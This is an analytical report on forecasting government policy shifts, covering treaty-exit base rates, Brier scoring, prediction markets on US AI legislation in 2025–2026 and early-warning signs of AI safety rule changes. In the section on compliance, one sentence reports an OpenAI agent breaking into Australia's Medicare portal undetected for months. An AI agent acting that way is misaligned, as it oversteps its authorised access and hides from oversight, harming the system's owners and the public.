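The same five exits produce a forecast of under 1 per cent or 66 per cent, depending on which members and years are counted. Counting all members understates the chance that Norway will leave, because most of them have no dangerous neighbour. Counting only the six since the invasion of Ukraine overstates it, because Norway faced the same choice in 2025 and stayed. Anyone who picks that group today also knows which members left, which can bias the choice. For Romania, which borders Ukraine but not Russia, it isn't clear which group to use.

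In January 2025 the choice of group would have mattered much less, because no country had ever left. Forecasters with no events to count sometimes add half an event. That would have given the six neighbours a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year, but five of them filed to leave by the end of 2025.

The formula also assumes that one exit doesn't make another more likely. If that were true, five members would give notice in the same year only about once in 500,000 years, even at a rate calculated with those five included. Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in a joint statement, so their four exits were close to a single decision. It may be better to count one wave of exits in nearly 28 years, or about 3.6 per cent a year for the treaty as a whole. A forecaster asked how many members will leave by 2030 should then put most of the probability on none, and more on several than the formula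 gives.

A constant rate also fits badly where policy follows elections. American landmine policy changed five times between January 2001 and December 2026, or 0.19 times a year, which implies a 33 per cent chance of another change before the next inauguration in January 2029. That estimate is probably too high, since each change reversed the policy of a president from the other party. If a Democrat takes office in 2029, the same rate will underestimate the chance of a change after the inauguration.

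Reversal rates for treaties are a poor guide to those for executive orders. On AI safety, the United States has moved at least one step on the position scale three times since January 2023. That is about 0.76 times a year, more than 600 times the rate of exits from the Ottawa Treaty. If the US rate holds, the chance of another move within a year is about one in two. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three events, one of which came with a new president.

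### Scoring forecasts against "nothing changes"

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over many questions. An event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0, so a forecaster who gives a law a 20 per cent chance of passing scores 0.04 if it fails and 0.64 if it passes. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

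Suppose ten governments consider a ban and one changes its stance. A forecaster who gives every government a zero chance of changing gets a Brier score of 0.10, and one who gives each a 10 per cent chance gets 0.09. Lower scores are better, so both look much better than the 0.25 earned by giving every government 50 per cent, although neither forecaster can tell the governments apart. A forecaster who gives 60 per cent to the government that changes and 20 per cent to each of the others scores 0.052, which is 42 per cent better than the constant 10 per cent forecast. When changes are rare, a low score mostly reflects their rarity, so skill is better measured by comparison with the base rate.

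Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known test of expert forecasting. Over about two decades, 284 people who made a living commenting on politics and economics gave more than 82,000 probabilities. Typically, they estimated the chances that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. As a group, they did worse than if they had given each possibility a one-third chance, and worse than simple rules that extended the recent past.

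Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, for which Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers. According to *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015), the top 2 per cent scored about 0.125 in the first year and the other volunteers about 0.185, on the scale used here. (The book gives 0.25 and 0.37 because its version of the Brier score is twice as large.) Tetlock's team picked the top group by its first-year results, which must have included some luck, but the group's lead did not shrink in later years. An hour of training improved ordinary volunteers' accuracy by about 10 per cent.

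Whether 0.125 is an impressive score depends on how many of the questions ended in change. If 15 per cent did, a person who knew that share and forecast a 15 per cent chance of change on every question would have scored about the same. Most of the questions also looked ahead a year or less, while many questions about treaties require forecasts of at least five years. In Tetlock's earlier study, expert accuracy had fallen close to chance by about five years out.

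The same problem arises when computer models forecast the fate of bills in Congress. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2017) tests such forecasts on nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015. Only 2,513 became law, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right about 96 per cent of the time. For new bills, facts such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party predicted the outcome better than the text did. Later, the latest version of the text was the better predictor, probably because serious bills get amended. Using the text and these facts together always worked best.

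The pass rate for single bills can mislead someone who wants to know whether any AI law will pass. If Congress had thirty AI bills, each with a 3.6 per cent chance of passing, and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 67 per cent. But the bills compete for the same floor time and face the same opponents, so they tend to fail together. Many of the bills that pass are uncontroversial, such as those that name post offices.

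A simple way to forecast UN votes is to assume that each government will vote as it did last year. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) developed a standard method for placing governments on a single scale by their General Assembly votes, which separates real changes of position from changes in what the Assembly votes on. A model built on these positions has to beat the simple forecast, which is right about most votes. For the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the simple forecast would have identified three of the six states that voted against, but missed Burundi, Israel and the United States, whose vote mattered most.

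*ForecastBench*, by Karger and colleagues, continually tests language models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 the top human forecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Based on the models' rate of improvement, the organisers projected that models would match the top forecasters around November 2026, with a range of late 2025 to early 2028. The questions cover market prices and economic statistics as well as politics, so the scores don't measure how well models forecast changes in government policy.

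### Forecasts of an American AI law

In January 2025, Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, put the chance of a US federal law regulating AI before 2026 at 65 per cent, though only 25 people had answered (*Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*). By that November the forecast had dropped to 1 per cent, according to the page for a related Metaculus question, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). A similar question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, also closed at 1 per cent. On the betting site Polymarket, the last trades on an AI safety bill in 2025 put the chance at 0.1 per cent, according to Struct, a site that tracks such trades.

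No such law passed. The forecasts of 1 per cent, made when the year was nearly over, score almost perfectly. The January forecast, made when the answer was still useful, scores 0.42, much worse than a coin toss. Some early forecasters may have had a broader definition of an AI law in mind. In 2025 Congress did pass a ban on publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it did not count for the RAND question because it regulates what people publish, not AI systems.

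Forecasters also had to judge a move away from restriction when Metaculus asked whether Biden's reporting requirements for AI developers would still be in place at the end of 2025. Trump had revoked the order behind them in January 2025. In November, the forecast was still 15 per cent on one version of the question, from a crowd that could include bots, and 5 per cent on another. Both forecasts were low enough to score well, but the change had already happened by then.

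Forecasters gave a law better odds for 2026, though their estimates varied a good deal. In March the price on Kalshi, another betting exchange, implied a 32 per cent chance, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. Polymarket's price implied 13 per cent on 30 May, according to Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026). Twelve days later, CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed the same market at 35 per cent. But that figure was just the midpoint between the best offer to buy, at 20 cents, and the best offer to sell, at 50 cents. People had traded $14 in a day, so the figure is poor evidence of what traders expected.

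By 5 December Congress had not passed such a law. If none passes by the end of the month, the Kalshi price scores 0.10, Polymarket's 13 per cent scores 0.02, and a forecast of zero probability scores zero.

### Did markets foresee the June order?

An executive order was easier to forecast, because the White House was known to be drafting one. Kalshi traders could buy contracts that paid a dollar if Trump ordered a federal review of AI models before their release, so a price of 18 cents implied an 18 per cent chance. Octagon AI (2026) recorded the prices on 9 May, and Trump signed his order on 2 June.

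Whether that order counts is debatable, because the review it set up is voluntary. Kalshi's rules required an action that set up or directed a review process, but did not clearly require the process to be compulsory. The table gives the Brier scores with the order counted and not counted. The last column assumes that Trump signs no other such order in 2026.

| Order signed before | Price on 9 May | Score if the June order counts | Score if it doesn't |
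|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 July 2026 | 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 1 January 2027 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average for always predicting no order | | 0.67 | 0 |

Traders did far better than someone who assumed that nothing would change if the order counts, and worse if it doesn't. All three contracts depend on the same event, so they amount to roughly one test. The price for an order before 2027 rose from 37 to 66 cents on 5 May and fell to 48 the next day, as news came out that officials were considering reviews and that three companies had agreed to voluntary testing.

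Polymarket ran a similar question with a deadline of 30 June. Its price was 18 cents on 31 May, 94 cents within hours of the signing and 60 cents two days later, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026). Shortly before it was 18 cents, the price had been 55 cents higher. Of the $62,100 traded on the question by 4 June, $61,100 had changed hands in the previous 24 hours. Hardly anyone had bet before the order came out, so the earlier prices carry little information.

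In late June, Orrery's market *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?* still stood at 59 per cent, although the order had been public for weeks. Traders were mostly betting on how the site would interpret its own rules.

### Binding requirements and restricted releases

The largest crowd, 820 forecasters on Metaculus, answered a stricter question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. To count, a federal law or executive order had to impose a new safety requirement on private AI developers in 2026, such as testing or incident reporting, based on how capable a model is. The forecast stood at 21 per cent in late July. The watered-down, voluntary June order did not meet these terms, and the site listed it as a reason for the forecast to fall.

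On Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a play-money market, a bot using a language model put the chance at 12 per cent in March. In early May, after reports that the White House was studying compulsory vetting, the bot consulted a Gemini model with web search, which gave 45 per cent, and switched its bet to yes. The market stood at 26 per cent on 9 May. If no binding rule appears before January, the squared error will be 0.20 for the bot's new forecast, 0.01 for its old one and 0.07 for the market's. The model seems to have treated a plan under discussion as a likely policy, but a single question is weak evidence about language models in general.

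Forecasters gave binding rules better odds over longer periods. In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, down from 35 per cent in August. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) asked whether that forecast would rise, and it did not.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from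 AI*, 2026). By the rate formula, the 2030 figure implies a rate of about 20 per cent a year if "by 2030" means the start of that year, or 15 per cent if it means the end.

Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count because the company had already released both models, so the panel's forecast stood. Still, the median expert had given the event a one-in-four chance by 2028, and something very close to it happened within days. The ruling follows the question's wording, but the June 2026 order is clearer evidence of whether governments were ready to stop a company from offering a model.

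Panel members who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and the EU enforcement powers due to begin in August. Those who expected a later one argued that governments don't need to act when companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

### The accord nobody was asked about

The September accord fits the argument that governments hold back when companies restrain themselves. It is voluntary, restricts no release and sets up no federal review, so it does not change any of these forecasts. Forecasters who gave low odds to binding rules were right as of the end of September, but their forecasts did not indicate that the most publicised AI agreement of the year was coming.

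Hardly anyone could have asked in advance about the accord's exact form, because the idea for it arose only in late September. In July, though, someone could have asked whether the White House would announce joint safety promises from several leading developers before October. The nearest precedent was Biden's announcement of July 2023, and one such event in three and a half years implies a chance of about 5 per cent in any two months. The summer's break-ins and the coming election were good reasons to forecast a higher chance. A forecaster who had stayed at 5 per cent would have scored 0.90, nearly as badly as one who had ruled the accord out.

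## Which early signs would point to a shift on AI safety rules?

Seven kinds of public sign have appeared before past shifts, some two weeks ahead and some a year ahead, but each has also appeared when no shift followed. A single sign seldom justifies more than tripling the odds of a shift. In early December 2026, the signs for binding AI rules are strongest in the United States, where Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January and a government review ends on 12 February. The signs in Britain conflict, because ministers want new powers over AI companies but reject a law on testing.

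### Seven signs and their record

Each sign in the table requires a public, dated text, so that two people following the same news should record it on the same day. A sign is a false alarm if the government has not moved a step on the position scale within twelve months. Lead times run from the sign to the first official text announcing the shift.

| Sign | Counts when | Lead time | False alarm |
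|---|---|---|---|
| Review ordered | Ministers publicly ask a named body whether the government's position should change | Finland, landmines: 4 months | US, landmines: review announced in 2009 |
| Cross-party demand | Members of the governing party and the main opposition, making up 5% of a chamber or sitting on an official committee, back one text asking for a named rule | US, lasers: 1 month | US, landmines: 68 senators in 2010 |
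| Legal review | A review that a law requires delivers its report | Australia, cloning: 12 months | Australia, cloning: 2011 report |
| New party | Another party wins the executive, or a chamber whose vote the rule needs | Britain, landmines: 3 weeks | US, autonomous weapons: 2017 and 2021 |
| Ally moves | A treaty ally announces a move past the government's own position | Finland, landmines: 2 weeks | Norway, landmines: 2025 |
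| Changed verb | The same office moves between "reject", "consider", "support" and "commit" | Finland, landmines: 3½ months | US, landmines: 1998 promise to join by 2006 |
| Company support | A developer that the rule would cover endorses a numbered bill or published draft | California: 3 weeks | California: Elon Musk's support for the bill vetoed in 2024 |

Finland gave the clearest warning. AFP's *Finland mulls reintroduction of banned anti-personnel mines* (2024) reports that the armed forces began studying mines in the summer of 2024, which the defence ministry confirmed on 28 November. The commander of the armed forces, General Janne Jaakkola, had called for a public discussion the week before. In December the Finnish Government's *President and Ministerial Committee on Foreign and Security Policy discuss the Government’s* (2024) announced that officials would assess whether to change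 Finland's position on the Ottawa Treaty. The military report was ready the following March, and the government decided on 1 April. The review gave forecasters four months' notice of the decision, while the report gave them only a few weeks.

The laser reversal gave less warning. Human Rights Watch dates the Pentagon's review to mid-1995, but Arkin connects it to the lasers sent to Somalia that January, so the lead time could be two to seven months. American officials publicly opposed a ban all summer, so anyone watching their statements for a changed verb would have missed the reversal. The congressional letter of 31 July came a month before the reversal, but Arkin does not give the signers' parties, and if all 51 were Democrats, the letter does not meet the definition.

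The American landmine review of 2009 showed nearly all the signs a forecaster would look for. Lobe (2010) reported that it would probably conclude before the autumn of 2010. A Democrat, Patrick Leahy, and a Republican, George Voinovich, organised the letter from 68 senators, and Human Rights Watch (2010) noted that one member from each party had done the same in the House. Yet in April 2012 the leaders of 76 organisations were still asking Obama to join the treaty, according to Jesuit Refugee Service's *International* (2012). He restricted mines in 2014, but the United States has never joined. Finland's government had told the public when to expect its report, which may be one reason its review produced a result. But a date doesn't guarantee a result, since Clinton's 1998 promise also had one and Bush dropped the promise in 2004.

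Forecasters can mark the dates of legal reviews and elections years in advance. The other signs appear without notice, usually after the government has begun to reconsider.

A rival's product coming to market is not on the list because it can push a government either way. The Chinese laser went on sale some months before Perry's decision and probably influenced it. In AI, though, a strong Chinese model would give officials both a reason to test models more carefully and the most common argument against slowing American companies down.

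### From signs to a probability

Forecasters apply likelihood ratios to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. The rule for updating is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Take an invented government, Arvenia, which has voluntary AI rules. Will it move up at least one step within a year? Suppose that in 100 comparable cases, each covering one government for one year, 10 governments moved up. The signs appeared as follows:

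| Sign | Before the 10 shifts | In the 90 cases without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Review ordered | 6 | 18 |
| Cross-party demand | 5 | 18 |
| Both | 4 | 8 |

The base rate for a shift is 10 per cent, which is odds of 0.11. Reviews came before 60 per cent of shifts and appeared in 20 per cent of the other cases, so if Arvenia orders a review, the odds triple to 0.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds (0.33 ÷ 1.33) gives a probability of 25 per cent.

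Next, legislators from both main parties write to demand a binding law. Taken alone, such letters have a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.20, or 2.5. Multiplying the previous odds by this gives odds of 0.83, or a probability of 45 per cent.

But 45 per cent is too high. In the table, only 4 of the 12 cases with both signs ended in a shift, which is 33 per cent. The letters are less informative once a review is under way, because legislators often write about reviews. Among the cases with a review, letters came before 4 of 6 shifts and appeared in 8 of the 18 other cases, so they were 1.5 times as common in cases that ended in a shift. Multiplying the odds of a shift after a review, 0.33, by 1.5 gives odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33 per cent. Each new sign needs the ratio it has among cases that already show the earlier signs.

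The absence of a sign is also evidence. If Arvenia had not ordered a review, the ratio would have been 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.5, and the probability would have fallen from 10 to about 5 per cent.

Real signs overlap as much as these invented ones. *Momentum Building for U.S. Accession to the Mine Ban Treaty* (Arms Control Association, 2010) reports that the 68 senators wrote in 2010 to applaud Obama for ordering a review. Without the review, there would have been no such letter. In Finland, the government's December announcement counts as both a review and a changed verb. The allies' move was not independent either. AFP reported that Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said in November 2024 that his country was "following the Finnish lead", four months before it joined the statement recommending withdrawal.

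Suppose a forecaster had started at 5 per cent and counted Jaakkola's interview, the review, the December announcement, the finished report and the allies' statement as five separate signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The forecaster would have reached 93 per cent. If all five reflected one change of mind, a single ratio of 3 gives 14 per cent. The right figure lay between the two, since Poland and the Baltic states had reasons of their own. Finland did leave, so double counting would have looked like skill, but the same method would have produced a confident mistake in the United States in 2010.

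Real likelihood ratios are hard to estimate. Among the ten decisions compared earlier, a change of government came before two of the six shifts and none of the four refusals. Adding half a case to each count, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of 3.6. If just one of the four refusals had followed a change of government, the ratio would be 1.2. The American record on autonomous weapons includes two such refusals.

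### Readings in early December 2026

| Sign | United States | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review ordered | Yes: 15 October, ends 12 February | None known | None known | None known |
| Cross-party demand | No: 19 November caucus named no rule | No: two legislators signed a November letter | Yes: 18 November | Does not apply |
| Legal review | None known | No: first full review due in 2029 | None known | None known |
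| New party | Yes: Congress, 3 November | No | No: new prime minister, same party | Does not apply |
| Ally moves | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Changed verb | Up in November, but only on joint rules with China | Up: 16 September | Up on incidents, 19 October; down on testing, 6 December | Up: 4 November |
| Company support | No: general support only | None known | None known | None known |

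The American election is a weaker sign than Labour's victory in Britain in 1997, because the Democrats won without gaining control of the executive. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Still, voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI.

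Several other American events look like signs but do not meet the definitions. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans. The 26 members make up 6 per cent of the House, but they have joined a forum and have not asked for a named rule. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards, but these groups are not legislators. Two days earlier, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan Senate talks. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, which is why company support counts only for a published text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since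 called for "strong regulation" in democracies, which is too general to count.

This year the EU has moved toward both looser and stricter AI rules. In June the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones parts of the AI Act, though Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). That would go further than the Act does. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents occurred and what they changed afterwards, but in doing so it is enforcing an existing rule. The EU also backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety,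 according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

In Britain, the early signs differ by type of rule. Around the time of the autumn Labour conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). On 12 October he promised amendments to a cyber security bill on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A week later the government tabled one that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). In November a Commons committee of seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat members urged legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listing ten gaps in British rules,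 including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

Then on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law. His reason was that Britain might lose access to the best models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The fear has some basis, because the Trump administration had earlier blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, although Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed its tests by mid-October. Reynolds's words put Britain at step 1 for compulsory testing, while the amendment keeps it at step 2 for incident reporting.

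China has no opposition party, so two of the seven signs can never appear there. Its officials were preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, with legislation to follow, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news digest that draws on Bloomberg. This account is second-hand and gives no timetable. Courts may matter as much. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a new opinion from the Supreme People's Court that none of the seven signs would have pointed to. Under it, the provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users.

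### Do lessons from weapons apply to AI?

Most of the lead times come from weapons, and AI differs in ways that could make the signs misleading. Far more money is at stake. The Army's blinding laser was planned as a $250 million programme, by Arkin's figure, which is small by the AI industry's standards, and leaders of AI companies are now major political donors. Newsweek reports that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving office, doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it". If Massie is right, cross-party letters and favourable reviews will be false alarms more often on AI than they were on weapons.

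Ownership also matters. The Pentagon could end the laser programme with one order because it was the only customer. Private companies own the leading AI models and sell them worldwide, and most countries have no such company. This reverses the pattern for landmines, where governments with little use for the weapon gave up little by banning it. Britain has few frontier developers to protect, but Reynolds resists a testing law because foreign companies might withhold their models.

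AI also changes much faster than landmines did. Trump signed his order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, while Finland took about nine months to go from starting its study to making its decision. A forecaster who checks the signs once a quarter could miss an entire shift.

Compliance with AI rules is hard to check, so governments may doubt that rivals would obey them. For example, an OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light, according to a security executive whom Muncaster quotes. Most AI rules are national laws, not treaties, so no signing ceremony forces a decision, and an ally's announcement probably has less influence than it did on the Ottawa Treaty.

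These differences are real, but the weapons cases already include some of them. Italy gave up landmines although it had been one of the main exporters. Limits on autonomous weapons would be just as hard to check, and governments' positions still track what they would lose from such limits. Cloning rules were mostly national laws about fast-moving science, and the legal review and the free vote brought about the shift there.

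Signs on the list also preceded three of four shifts in AI policy. New parties came to power shortly before Britain's promise of a law in 2024 and the American repeal in 2025, and California's governor appointed his expert panel a year before he signed a law. The public warning before the American order of June 2026 was about a month of press reports that officials were considering reviews, which is not on the list. These cases are weak evidence that the signs will predict the next shift, because anyone drawing up the list now already knows about them.

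Signs that depend on how governments work, such as elections, reviews and legal deadlines, should carry over best to AI, because a minister facing a report or a new majority is in much the same position whatever the technology. Allies' moves and company support are less certain guides. No weapons case tests company support, whose only success so far is one Californian law.
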